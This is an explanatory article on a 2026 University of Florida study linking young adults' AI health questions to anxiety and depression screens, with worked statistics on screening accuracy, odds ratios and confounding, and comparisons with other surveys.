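# The 2026 study linking young adults' AI health questions to anxiety and depression

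## Screening questionnaires, odds and the use of AI for health questions

The University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) describes a study led by Yusen Zhai that covered nearly 100,000 young adults. Those who put health questions to generative AI (software such as ChatGPT or Claude that writes new text on request) had 52% higher odds than others of screening positive for anxiety and 46% higher odds of screening positive for depression. This association does not by itself show what causes what.

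About a third of US adults now ask AI about symptoms, illness or treatment. If this habit makes people more anxious, many people are exposed to that risk. But anxious people may simply have more questions, in which case the habit may be harmless or even a sign that they are looking for help. Telling which explanation is right depends partly on what surveys of this kind measure.

### What a positive screen means

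Large surveys usually measure depression with the PHQ-9 and anxiety with the GAD-7, two short questionnaires that people fill in themselves. The PHQ-9 has nine items, one for each symptom in the standard psychiatric definition of depression, including low mood, poor sleep and tiredness. The GAD-7 has seven items, which cover symptoms such as nervousness, uncontrollable worry and restlessness. On both, respondents report how often each problem has bothered them over the past two weeks. Each answer is scored 0 for "not at all", 1 for "several days", 2 for "more than half the days" or 3 for "nearly every day", so PHQ-9 totals range from 0 to 27 and GAD-7 totals from 0 to 21.

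A total of 10 or more on either questionnaire usually counts as a positive screen, and 10 is also where "moderate" symptoms begin on both scales. This threshold is not very high. Someone who answers "several days" to four GAD-7 items and "more than half the days" to the other three scores exactly 10, and a student could do that in the two weeks before exams without having any disorder.

A cut-off's accuracy depends on its sensitivity, the share of people with the disorder who score at or above it, and its specificity, the share of people without the disorder who score below it. *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues, 2006) estimated both for the GAD-7 in US primary care clinics. A psychologist or psychiatric social worker who did not know the patients' scores interviewed 965 of them by telephone within a week of their visit and diagnosed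 generalized anxiety disorder in 73. At a cut-off of 10, sensitivity was 89% and specificity 82%. Those are good figures for a form that takes a couple of minutes, but only 29% of the patients who screened positive had the disorder.

The PHQ-9 performs similarly. Its developers compared it with interviews of 580 primary care patients and found that a cut-off of 10 had 88% sensitivity and 88% specificity for major depression. Of the 103 patients who scored 10 or higher, 36 had major depression, 34 had a milder depressive disorder and 33 had no depressive disorder. Negeri and colleagues later pooled data on 44,503 people and found 85% for both measures, according to *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*.

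It can seem odd that a test which is right 85% of the time should produce so many wrong positives. The reason is that people without the disorder usually far outnumber people with it. Take 1,000 people of whom 10% have major depression, and give the PHQ-9 the pooled accuracy of 85% and 85%:

- Of the 100 people with depression, 85 screen positive.
- Of the 900 people without it, 15% screen positive anyway, which is 135 people.
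- That makes 220 positive screens, and 135 of them, or 61%, are false.

If the prevalence rises to 30%, the same test gives 255 true positives and 105 false ones, so the share of positives that are false drops to 29%. By contrast, *Assessing anxiety among adolescents in Hong Kong* found that only about 7% of the teenagers who scored 10 or more on the GAD-7 had generalized anxiety disorder, mainly because the disorder was rare in that sample.

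The validation work on adult patients may also overstate how accurate the questionnaires are for students. Spitzer and Kroenke's patients had a mean age of 47. Pranckeviciene and colleagues tested the PHQ-9 on 560 university students with a mean age of about 23, of whom 14.5% had a depressive episode. The systematic review *Optimal cut-offs of depression screening tools during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that the best cut-off in that study was 11, and even at that cut-off sensitivity was 78% and specificity only 67%. At those rates, roughly seven in ten positive screens would be false. The exact numbers deserve little weight because they come from one sample that was 82% female, but these students are much more like the young adults in the 2026 study than clinic patients are.

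The cut-off of 10 is also open to question. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* examined 100 studies of the PHQ-9 and found that the best-performing cut-off ranged from 3 to 18, with a median of 10. Much of that variation is probably due to chance, since the typical study included only 28 people with major depression. For the GAD-7, a meta-analysis cited in *Screening and Assessment for Psychological Distress among Burn Survivors* favored a cut-off of 8, with similar performance from 7 to 10. *The reliability and diagnostic accuracy of the GAD-7 and GAD-2* found the best balance at 5 in Latvian primary care.

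If the questionnaire errs equally often among people who ask AI about health and people who don't, its errors shrink a real difference between the groups but don't create a false one. Suppose that 30% of one group and 20% of the other have depression. With 85% sensitivity and specificity, 36% and 29% would screen positive, so the gap would shrink from ten percentage points to seven. Errors that are more common in one group are a bigger concern. The PHQ-9 counts tiredness, poor sleep and changes in appetite, which are also symptoms of many physical illnesses, and people with a physical illness have an obvious reason to ask AI about their health. Some of them would score as depressed for reasons that have little to do with mood.

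Many people who screen positive but don't meet the formal diagnosis are still having a hard time. In their validation study of the GAD-7, Spitzer and colleagues found that 96% of patients who scored 10 or more had had symptoms for at least a month, and 67% for at least six months. It is therefore fair to read a higher rate of positive screens as a higher rate of distress, but not as a higher rate of illness. They also found a correlation of 0.75 between anxiety and depression scores. A survey that finds a link with both has not found two independent pieces of evidence, because to a large extent the same people screen positive for both.

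### Odds and probabilities

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. "52% greater odds" means an odds ratio of 1.52, which readers can easily misread as "52% more likely".

Suppose 50 of 100 AI users screen positive, compared with 40 of 100 non-users. The users' odds are 50 to 50, or 1, and the non-users' odds are 40 to 60, or about 0.67. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.5, so the users' odds are 50% greater. But the users are only 1.25 times as likely to screen positive, because their probability is 50% compared with 40% for non-users.

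If $p_1$ is the probability in the first group and $p_0$ the probability in the second, then

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)} = \frac{p_1}{p_0} \times \frac{1-p_0}{1-p_1}$$

The first factor on the right is the ratio of probabilities, which most readers have in mind. The second factor distorts that ratio. When the outcome is rare, both $1-p_0$ and $1-p_1$ are close to 1, so the distortion almost disappears. For example, with 15 cases per 1,000 in one group and 10 per 1,000 in the other, the ratio of probabilities is 1.5 and the odds ratio is 1.51. In the example with 50% and 40%, the second factor is 0.6 divided by 0.5, or 1.2, which raises the ratio of probabilities of 1.25 to an odds ratio of 1.5.

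So an odds ratio means little without knowing how common the outcome is. An odds ratio of 1.5 raises a baseline of 1% to about 1.5%, a baseline of 10% to about 14%, and a baseline of 40% to 50%. Odds ratios exaggerate relative risk most when the outcome is common, and positive screens for anxiety and depression are very common among young adults, the group in the Florida study.

Researchers still have good reason to use odds ratios. Logistic regression, the standard statistical model for a yes-or-no outcome, produces them directly and lets researchers compare people while holding age, income and other factors constant. Headlines become misleading when they report odds as likelihood.

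### What a single survey can show about cause

A cross-sectional survey, which measures everything once, can establish how common something is and whether two things go together. A very large one can do both with great precision, but it cannot establish which came first. The questionnaires cover only the past two weeks, so they do not show when a person's symptoms began. A student who scores 14 on the GAD-7 today and has used ChatGPT for health questions may have been anxious since the age of twelve, or may have begun to worry after asking it about a headache.

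AI use could cause distress, but distress could just as well lead people to ask AI health questions. The second possibility is called reverse causation, because the supposed effect is really the cause. The University of Florida mentions both possibilities and leaves the direction open. Both could also be true, since worry could prompt a question whose answer prompts more worry. A single survey would show only that worry and questions occur together.

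Confounding is a different problem, because it can produce a link when neither thing affects the other at all. A confounder is a third factor that influences both. Imagine a campus of 1,000 students, 200 of whom have a chronic illness. Among the ill students 60% ask AI about health and 60% screen positive for depression; among the healthy ones 20% ask and 30% screen positive. Suppose further that asking AI has no effect whatever on mood, so that within each group askers and non-askers screen positive at the same rate. Now ignore illness and compare all askers with everybody else:

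| | Screen positive | Screen negative | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask AI about health (280) | 120 | 160 | 43% |
| Do not ask (720) | 240 | 480 | 33% |

The odds ratio is 1.5, about the size of the ones in the Florida study, and every bit of it comes from illness.

The usual remedy is adjustment, which means comparing people who are alike on the suspected factor. On the imaginary campus, comparing ill students with ill students and healthy with healthy brings the odds ratio down to exactly 1. But adjustment works only for factors that the survey asked about, and only as well as it measured them. A single yes-or-no question about chronic illness would group mild asthma with cancer and leave some of the confounding in place. Adjusting for other factors also does nothing about reverse causation. A sample of 100,000 makes chance a poor explanation for a gap of several percentage points,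 but it doesn't remove confounding or reverse causation.

### How many people ask AI about health

Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) provides the most recent national figure, from a survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. It found that 34% of adults, and 44% of those aged 18 to 29, use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing their symptoms, the use most relevant to worry, and about a fifth use them to understand lab results. Health use is most common among young adults, Asian Americans and college graduates, so people who ask chatbots about health differ from those who don't in more ways than their use of AI.

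Other polls give somewhat lower figures, largely because they ask about a shorter period. In a February and March poll by the health policy organization KFF (2026), 32% of adults said they had used AI for physical or mental health information in the past year. West Health (2026), working with Gallup, found in late 2025 that one in four had done so in the past 30 days. Search engines are still used much more than AI. In the KFF poll, 68% of adults had used one for health information, and in a YouGov survey, 24% of Americans said they turn to search engines first, compared with 8% for AI tools.

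In a second poll, from May, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. The Florida data date from 2023 to 2024, when the people who asked AI about health were a smaller group of early adopters. The characteristics that distinguished them from other people may not distinguish the much larger group that asks today.

Company figures show the same growth worldwide. In January 2026, Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) reported that, by OpenAI's count, more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. By July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the number at more than 300 million. These totals include many questions unrelated to fear of illness, such as how to plan a healthier routine. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than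 40 million people a day send ChatGPT a message about healthcare.

Most of these figures mix two uses that may relate to distress quite differently. One is the AI health question, which might concern a rash or a blood test. The other is AI mental health support, where someone asks a chatbot for advice or comfort about their own state of mind. The KFF poll from early 2026 comes closest to separating them. It found that 29% of adults had used AI for physical health in the past year and 16% for mental health. Among those aged 18 to 29, the figures were 36% and 28%. Since 32% of all adults had done at least one, about 13% had done both, and only about 3% had used AI for mental health alone.

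Even KFF's mental health category combines different uses of AI. Eleven percent of adults had looked up symptoms or general information about a mental health condition, and 9% had talked through personal concerns with the AI as they might with a companion. When a survey question mentions only "health", respondents must decide whether either use counts. If they decide it does, some of those who report asking health questions will have asked about the symptoms that the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 measure, which makes a link with positive screens almost guaranteed.

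## What the Florida study did and found

Yusen Zhai, an assistant professor in the University of Florida's College of Education, led the study. His team used data collected from 2023 to 2024 to compare how many people screened positive for anxiety and depression among those who had used generative AI for health-related questions and those who had not. The table shows the figures the University of Florida published, plus three columns calculated from them.

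| | Asked AI about health | Did not ask | Gap | Ratio of probabilities | Odds ratio from the percentages | Odds ratio the university reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | about 52% | about 43% | 9 points | 1.21 | 1.44 | 1.52 |
| Depression | about 47% | about 38% | 9 points | 1.24 | 1.45 | 1.46 |

The odds of anxiety are 52 to 48 (1.08) among those who asked and 43 to 57 (0.75) among the rest. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.44. For depression, the odds are 47 to 53 and 38 to 62, which gives a ratio of 1.45.

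People who asked AI were 21% more likely to screen positive for anxiety than those who didn't (52% versus 43%), and 24% more likely to screen positive for depression. The "52% more likely" figure for anxiety is the increase in the odds of screening positive. If it were the increase in probability, about 65% of those who asked would have screened positive, since 43% times 1.52 is 65%. The same misreading for depression would give 55% instead of the actual 47%. The increase in the odds for anxiety and the share of askers who screened positive for it are both 52% by coincidence.

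The university worded its announcement correctly. It opens by saying that users are "more likely" to screen positive, without giving a number, and uses the 52% and 46% figures only for odds. But a reader who combines the two statements would wrongly conclude that users are 52% or 46% more likely to screen positive.

A gap of nine points is large for a whole population, because it means nine more positive screens for every 100 people who ask AI than for every 100 who don't. But a counselor who learns that a student asks ChatGPT about symptoms learns only a little about whether that student is anxious, since 48% of those who asked AI screened negative for anxiety and 43% of those who didn't ask screened positive.

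### What the adjustment did

The link remained after the researchers accounted for factors including age, race and ethnicity, biological sex and socioeconomic status. The university doesn't state whether the odds ratios of 1.52 for anxiety and 1.46 for depression come from before or after this adjustment. The anxiety percentages, which round to 52% and 43%, would give an unadjusted odds ratio between 1.38 and 1.50, so 1.52 is most likely the adjusted figure. The rounded depression percentages allow an unadjusted ratio between 1.39 and 1.51, so 1.46 could be either.

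If that is right, adjustment made the link with anxiety slightly stronger. This may be surprising, because adjustment is meant to remove the part of a link that other factors explain. A possible explanation is the mix of men and women in each group. Women tend to score higher than men on anxiety questionnaires, and a preprint on US college students, *Use of AI for Health Purposes and Its Association with Anxiety*, found that women were less likely than men to use AI for health. If the same was true in the Florida sample, the group that asked AI had a larger share of men, which would have hidden part of the difference in anxiety until the researchers compared people of the same sex.

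The other possible reason is that odds ratios can rise after adjustment even without confounding. Suppose that half of all people are at low risk of anxiety and half at high risk, and that both halves are equally likely to ask AI. Among those who don't ask, 20% of the low-risk half and 70% of the high-risk half screen positive. If the odds of screening positive are 1.5 times as high among those who ask in each half, their rates are about 27% and 78%. Across both halves, 52.5% of those who ask and 45% of those who don't screen positive, which gives an odds ratio of only 1.35. Adjusting for risk would raise it to 1.5.

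So the small rise from 1.44 to 1.52 deserves little attention. It matters more that the link didn't shrink, because that makes it unlikely that differences in age, race, sex or income account for much of it. Physical illness, which is not among the four factors the university names, is an obvious candidate for explaining much of the link.

### What the announcement leaves out

The university's announcement doesn't name the survey or give the wording of the AI question. Nor does it say how many people were asked it, how many said yes, or which scores counted as a positive screen. Press releases often leave such details to the journal article, but without them it is hard to know exactly what the headline numbers mean.

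The rate for the whole sample must lie between the rates for its two groups, so between 43% and 52% of all respondents screened positive for anxiety and between 38% and 47% for depression. Both rates are probably near the lower end, since most people were not yet asking AI about health at the time. KFF reported that 17% of US adults used AI for health information at least monthly in June 2024. If 17% of the Florida sample had asked AI about health, the overall rates would be about 44.5% for anxiety and 39.5% for depression.

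These rates are high. Even among young adults who did not ask AI about health, more than two in five screened positive for anxiety.

### The Healthy Minds Study

The Healthy Minds Study, a yearly web survey of mental health among US college students, is the best-documented survey to compare with the Florida study. The Healthy Minds Network, a research group based at the University of Michigan and three other universities, runs it. According to the network's *2023-2024 Data Report*, 104,729 students at 196 colleges and universities took part that year. Of them, 34% scored 10 or more on the GAD-7, and 38% scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9.

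The network reports that 47% of students screened positive for at least one of the two conditions, which means that about 25% screened positive for both. Roughly three-quarters of the students who screened positive for anxiety therefore also screened positive for depression.

Colleges volunteer for the survey and pay to take part. Each supplies a list of current students aged 18 or over, either a random sample or everyone, and in 2023–24 colleges with fewer than 8,000 students supplied everyone. The Healthy Minds Network's *Healthy Minds Study Research Design* (2023) describes what usually happens next. Students get an email with a personal link, then up to three reminders five to seven days apart, and sometimes a fourth at the college's request. The survey takes 20 to 25 minutes. Everyone invited in the United States enters a draw for ten $100 gift cards and two $500 gift cards. Some colleges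 instead use a single anonymous link, which they can share by email, on social media or on flyers.

The network expected about 20% of students to respond. In 2023–24 only 9% did, so it took well over a million invitations to get 104,729 responses. In *College mental health and the digital care transition* (2026), Arévalo Guadalupe, Gamboa Tama and Gamboa Tama compared seven rounds of the survey and found that response rates had fallen from 15% in early 2021 to 8% in 2024–25. They warn that the large samples of recent years reflect the number and size of the colleges taking part, not better participation.

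Women respond more often than men, so the network gives men's answers extra weight to match the sex ratio of each college's enrollment. It also gives each college the same total weight so that a few very large campuses don't dominate the national figures. Neither correction accounts for the possibility that students who answer a long email survey about mental health are more distressed than those who don't.

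That kind of bias would distort the share of students who screen positive. It could also distort the link with AI use, depending on who responds. If distressed students were twice as likely to respond whether or not they used AI, the odds ratio would stay the same. It would change if students with one combination of distress and AI use were overrepresented. For example, if AI use and anxiety were unrelated in the population, but 13% of anxious AI users responded and 9% of everyone else did, the survey would show an odds ratio of 13 divided by 9, or 1.44, the same as the Florida percentages give for anxiety. There is no evidence that this happened, and I'd guess that most students decide whether to fill in a survey for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. But at a 9% response rate, a difference of four percentage points in one group would be enough to produce that odds ratio, and a larger sample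 would not correct it.

### Did the Florida data come from Healthy Minds?

The researchers may have used Healthy Minds data, but this is an inference because the university doesn't identify its source. The size and dates fit, and Zhai refers to the people concerned as "students" when he talks about AI as a way to seek help. He has also worked with national data on college students before, examining diagnoses among US students from 2017 to 2022 in *Trends in Diagnosed Posttraumatic Stress Disorder and Acute Stress Disorder* (Zhai and Du, 2024). The Healthy Minds Network, in *Healthy Minds Data*, invites outside researchers to request its data sets. The preprint on anxiety and AI use drew on the 2023–24 Healthy Minds data, so at least some students in that round answered a question about using AI for health.

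The factors the study adjusted for also match. The Healthy Minds Network's *The Healthy Minds Study (HMS)* (2024), the questionnaire for the following year, asks for age, race and ethnicity, and sex assigned at birth. It also includes several questions about money, such as how stressful the student's finances are and whether they were stressful growing up. This is weak evidence, though, because most large surveys of young people ask similar things.

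The anxiety rates are the main problem for this theory. In the Healthy Minds report, 34% of students screened positive for anxiety, compared with at least 43% in the Florida study. The Florida study also found more anxiety than depression in both of its groups, whereas Arévalo Guadalupe and her co-authors found more depression than anxiety in all seven rounds of Healthy Minds. Anxiety never rose above 37% in those rounds.

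If the data are the same, something in the analysis must account for the difference. There are a few candidates.

The Florida study covers "young adults", but 17% of the Healthy Minds sample was 31 or older. Excluding those students would raise the anxiety rate if they are less anxious than younger ones, but only to 41% even if none of them had screened positive. It would also leave about 87,000 people, which is hard to describe as "nearly 100,000". An age limit of 35 would leave about 93,000, but would change the rate even less.

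An analysis without the network's weights would include a larger share of women. If 40% of women and 26% of men screened positive for anxiety, raising the share of women from 57% to 70% would increase the overall rate from 34% to about 36%, far short of 43%. Leaving out the weights would also give more influence to colleges with many respondents, but the size of that effect is harder to guess.

A lower cut-off on the GAD-7 would raise the anxiety rate without changing the depression rate. Some researchers prefer a cut-off of 8 instead of 10. In the Healthy Minds data, 18% of students scored from 10 to 14, an average of between 3% and 4% for each point on the scale. Scores of 8 and 9 are probably at least as common, so lowering the cut-off to 8 would add at least 7 percentage points and bring the anxiety rate into the low 40s.

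A lower cut-off seems by far the best explanation for the high anxiety rate. Differences in age or weighting should raise the depression rate too, because so many of the same students screen positive for both. But the depression rates in the Florida study fit the Healthy Minds figure of 38% quite well, assuming that only a minority of the sample had asked AI about health. Only the anxiety rate doesn't fit, which is what we would expect if the researchers used a lower cut-off for anxiety and the usual one for depression. Alternatively, the Florida team may have used a different survey.

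If the study used a lower cut-off than usual, the 52% and 43% include many people whose symptoms were too mild to count as a positive screen under the usual definition. The comparison between the two groups would still be fair, since the same cut-off applied to both.

### Who answered the AI question, and what it asked

The comparison may be based on fewer than the "nearly 100,000" people cited. In the 2024–25 Healthy Minds questionnaire, the AI questions were an elective module. Every college uses the three standard modules, on demographics, mental health and use of services, and typically chooses one elective from a list that also includes overall health, substance use and financial stress. Most students that year would not have seen the AI questions. Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Highly Distressed Students Use AI for Mental Health* describes a study that used the 2024–25 data and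 had 675 students from two institutions.

The arrangement in 2023–24 may have been different, and the Florida team may have had answers on AI from almost everyone. The number matters because it determines how precise the odds ratio is. With $a$ and $b$ for the numbers of askers who screen positive and negative, and $c$ and $d$ for the same numbers among non-askers, the standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio is approximately

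$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}+\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{d}}$$

The smallest of the four groups has the most influence on the result. If 100,000 people answered and 20,000 of them had asked AI about health, an odds ratio of 1.44 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 1.39 to 1.48. With 675 people split evenly between askers and non-askers, the interval would be about 1.06 to 1.95. Only the larger sample would give a precise estimate of the link's size, since the smaller one would barely show that a link exists.

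The 2024–25 module also shows why the wording of the questions matters. It asks how often students have used generative AI for a list of purposes, with separate items for physical health, mental health, and companionship "when feeling lonely." The physical health examples include weight loss and identifying symptoms of sickness, and the mental health examples include identifying symptoms and ideas for treatment. If the Florida study used similar questions, its result could describe people who asked about a sore throat, people who asked about their depression, or both.

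The answer options raise another difficulty. They range from "almost constantly" to "never", and the lowest option above "never" is "less often than several times a week". A student who asked about a rash once in the spring would have to choose the same option as one who asks about symptoms every weekend. Any analysis that divides students into users and non-users also groups both with students who ask several times a day. The university's published figures compare only users with non-users, so they don't show whether people who ask more often are more distressed.

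### The limits that Zhai and the university state

The university says the findings don't establish that generative AI causes anxiety or depression, or show that anxious or depressed people are necessarily more likely than others to ask AI about health. The second caveat makes sense as a point about cause, since the study can't tell whether distress *leads* people to ask. Taken literally, it is odd, because the odds ratio is $ad/bc$, with the letters used above, whether one compares the distress of askers and non-askers or the AI use of distressed and non-distressed people. So if those who asked AI had 44% greater odds of screening positive for anxiety, those who screened positive also had 44% greater odds of having asked.

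Zhai thinks some distressed people may ask AI questions as a first step toward support, and that repeatedly asking for reassurance may reinforce worry in some users. "It's hard to say AI is bad or wrong," he said. He thinks how people use it matters more than whether they use it.

He also describes the results as an early indication, because the data come from a time when chatbots had only recently become widely available. He thinks asking them about health may have become more common since then, and the polls support this. The chatbots of 2023 and 2024 were also much less capable than the ones young adults use now, so even if their answers made some people more anxious, today's answers might have a different effect.

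## Whether other surveys find the same link

Other surveys usually find more distress among people who use generative AI heavily or use it for their mental health. Hardly any cover health questions in general, as the Florida study did. The preprint on anxiety and AI use for health comes closest, but it draws on Healthy Minds data from 2023–24 and may include many of the same students as the Florida study. The rest cover either AI use for any purpose or only AI mental health support.

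### AI use for any purpose

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) uses an online opinion survey that 20,847 adults took between April 20 and May 27, 2025. Respondents reported how often they used AI, on a seven-step scale from "never" to "multiple times a day", and whether they used it for personal reasons, work or school. They also filled in the PHQ-9. About 10% used AI every day and 54% had never used it.

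Among the daily users, 32.0% scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. After the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education, income, race and ethnicity, and whether people lived in a city, the odds ratio was 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46). They found similar links with anxiety and irritability.

The difference in average depression scores was small. People who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, which is about one step on a single PHQ-9 item. People who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher than non-users. If AI use itself caused depression, one might expect these heaviest users to score higher than once-a-day users. They did not, but the two estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest increase with heavier use.

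The purpose of use mattered more. People who used AI for personal reasons scored 0.31 points higher on the PHQ-9 than people who used it equally often but not for personal reasons. Using it for work or school made no significant difference. "Personal" is a crude category that includes both finding recipes and talking about a breakup, but the result does suggest that the link has little to do with using a chatbot as such.

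The results by age make this survey hard to use as support for the Florida study. In the paper's summary, Perlis and colleagues describe the link as holding "particularly among younger users", but their detailed results don't support that. They found no significant link among people aged 18 to 24 or those 65 or older. The odds ratio was 1.32 among people aged 25 to 44 and 1.54 among those aged 45 to 64.

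That isn't good evidence that young adults are different, because only 214 of the respondents aged 18 to 24 used AI daily. If 40% of the other young respondents screened positive for depression and the true odds ratio was 1.29, as in the whole sample, the confidence interval would run from about 0.97 to 1.72, and the survey would miss the link more than half the time. It would miss an odds ratio of 1.46, the size of the Florida link with depression, about a quarter of the time. The researchers found that the link varied significantly with age, but their test covered all four age groups at once and doesn't show which of them differ.

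The survey's main weakness is its sample. Respondents belonged to commercial panels and chose to take part, so there is no response rate, and weighting can only correct for characteristics like age and education. The researchers also checked whether social media use explained the link, and adjusting for it changed nothing. But only 20% of the sample reported using social media daily, which looks far too low for US adults and makes the check less reassuring.

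*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, a survey of 952 people, found a stronger link between heavy use and distress. It measured distress with a questionnaire on unusual experiences, such as hearing things that other people can't, and how much they bother the person. People who had used generative AI scored 13.9 on average and people who never had scored 13.1, a difference that chance could easily produce. But the 13% of users who used it several times a day or more averaged 21.8, compared with 12.7 for other users. That gap is about half a standard deviation, roughly three times as large as the gap in depression scores between daily users and everyone else in the survey by Perlis and colleagues. Psychosis risk differs from anxiety and depression, so the two results need not match.

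*New Horizons in Higher Education*, a survey of 298 health sciences students in the United Arab Emirates, also found more anxiety and depression among chatbot users. Its odds ratios of 1.05 and 1.02 probably give the change in odds for each extra point on a long symptom scale, so they look negligible but add up over many points. The figures also seem to contain an error, because the confidence intervals are badly lopsided on a logarithmic scale, where they should extend equally far on both sides of the odds ratio. The survey can therefore be used as evidence of the link's direction but not its size.

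### AI mental health support

Allem and colleagues' (2026) survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24 is the most relevant to the age group in the Florida study. According to 24 Канал's *Молодь дедалі частіше звертається до ШІ замість психологів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the findings, 34.1% had used generative AI for help with psychological problems at some point, and 27% in the past month. Earlier estimates for young people were 22.2% in 2024 and 24.1% in 2025.

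After adjustment, those who had recently used chatbots this way had 2.29 times the odds of reporting clinically significant symptoms of depression and 1.88 times the odds for anxiety. Both odds ratios are higher than the Florida study's for the same conditions. They also come from the age group in which Perlis and colleagues found no link with AI use in general, which is another reason to give that null result little weight.

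When asked why they used chatbots for support, 58.4% of users cited availability at any hour. Half felt less judged than they would by a person, and 36% said chatbots cost less than therapy. Distressed people have more reason than others to care about all three.

Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, found a somewhat weaker link in a late October 2025 survey of 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49. They asked how many days in a typical week people used generative AI or chatbots "to discuss or deal with your mental health concerns". About 35% did so at least one day a week. They measured distress with the PHQ-4, which has two questions about depression and two about anxiety, and counted a score of 6 or more out of 12 as moderate to severe symptoms. People with such symptoms had 1.71 times the odds of using AI for support, with a confidence interval of 1.36 to 2.15.

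This figure probably understates the link compared with the other surveys, because Ueda and colleagues adjusted for suicidal thoughts and past or current counseling as well as the usual demographic factors. Suicidal thoughts and counseling are themselves signs of distress, so adjusting for them removes some of the difference the odds ratio is meant to measure. Current counseling alone had an odds ratio of 2.14.

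Respondents who had thought about killing themselves in the past year were no more likely than others to use AI for support (the odds ratio was 1.03), but they had 2.42 times the odds of being heavy users, defined as using it daily or for long sessions on several days a week. Only 99 people in the sample met that definition, and the confidence interval runs from 1.49 to 3.95. A survey that measured only whether people use AI would have missed this link.

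This sample also came from a commercial panel, and the invitation described a survey about seeking help for mental health. Seventy percent of respondents had seen a mental health professional at some point, which suggests that the invitation attracted people with experience of mental health problems. The 35% rate of using AI for support may therefore be well above the true rate.

Liu and colleagues analyzed answers to the 2024–25 Healthy Minds survey from 675 students at two institutions. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where Liu works, reports that 18% had used AI for mental health. Students with moderate depression, severe depression, severe anxiety or suicidality were each roughly twice as likely to have used it. Students with severe depression were not clearly more likely to use it than those with moderate depression, but the sample couldn't reliably show such a difference because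 only about 120 students had used AI for mental health. If a tenth of the sample had severe depression, an odds ratio of 2 would have a confidence interval of about 1.1 to 3.5.

Two colleges also can't represent all US colleges. Asian students, for example, had about twice the odds of using AI for mental health, so the share of students who use it this way depends partly on who attends the two colleges.

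All of these surveys compare people who use AI for support with everyone else, including people who don't use AI at all. A study by Dorit Hadar Shoval and colleagues avoids this by including only adults who already use generative AI. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports that nearly a third of these users had used it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Among users with severe psychological distress, the share was almost half.

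If the shares are a third and a half, the odds are 0.5 and 1, and the odds ratio is 2. Comparing severely distressed users with the remaining users, instead of with all users, would make the ratio slightly higher. These percentages aren't adjusted for age or anything else, but they show that distressed people being more likely to have a ChatGPT account doesn't fully explain the link.

### Friends, family and professionals

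Allem and colleagues found that young adults who used AI for support were 50% more likely than others to turn to friends and 63% more likely to turn to family, 24 Канал reports. This contradicts the expectation that people who confide in a chatbot have nobody else to talk to. If these figures are odds ratios, like those for depression and anxiety, the differences in likelihood are smaller than 50% and 63%, but AI users would still be more likely to do both.

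The survey by Ueda and colleagues supports this. People who had no close friend to confide in were, if anything, slightly less likely to use AI for support, though that difference could be due to chance. Respondents could also choose up to three places they usually turned to with a mental health concern. About 60% chose family and a similar share chose friends, far more than chose AI.

The simplest explanation is that people who have more to discuss talk to more people, and also to chatbots. Some people may also seek help more readily than others, whatever their level of distress. Neither survey can show whether AI users would have talked to their friends more if chatbots didn't exist.

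The findings on professional help conflict. Allem and colleagues found no significant link between using chatbots for support and seeking professional help, which is a little surprising if the users are more distressed. Ueda and colleagues found a strong link. In their survey, 80% of those who used AI for support had seen a professional at some point, compared with 65% of the rest. The difference may be partly because Ueda and colleagues asked about respondents' whole lifetimes, and people up to the age of 49 have had more time to see a therapist than people under 25. The cost of therapy may also matter, since young adults often can't afford it.

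Most of the AI users who had ever seen a professional said their visits were as frequent as before they began using AI for support, while 28% went less often and 14% more often. Among heavy users, about half went less often. These figures rely on people's own recollections, and someone whose therapy ended for unrelated reasons would also report fewer visits.

### Surveys that found no link

*Beyond Frequency* (Cao, Zhai and Zheng, 2026) provides the most informative null result. It analyzed a survey of 3,283 university students, mostly in the Chinese region of Guangxi. (Yue Zhai, its coauthor, is not the Yusen Zhai who led the Florida study.) Students reported how often they used AI tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek for study or work, and completed a ten-item questionnaire about depressive symptoms over the past week. After adjustment for family background and other factors, students who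 used AI more often had almost the same level of symptoms as those who used it less. The standardized coefficient was −0.016, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

With more than 3,000 students, that estimate should be accurate to within about 0.03 or 0.04, which makes even a weak positive link unlikely. But the question was about study and work, and Perlis and colleagues also found no link for those two purposes, so the two surveys agree more than their headlines suggest.

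Cao and colleagues also asked students which of eight purposes they used AI for. Those who used it to search for information tended to have fewer depressive symptoms, and those who used it for chat or emotional companionship tended to have more. The first result is only weak evidence against the Florida study. Health questions would most naturally count as searching for information, but most students' searches presumably concern coursework, and few ask about a lump or a panic attack.

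An average of zero can also result from effects that cancel out. The more often students used AI, the more competent they felt with it, which was linked to fewer depressive symptoms. But frequent users also felt more anxious when they couldn't use AI, which was linked to more depressive symptoms. This second link is hard to interpret because students who are generally anxious are likely to agree that they feel anxious without AI.

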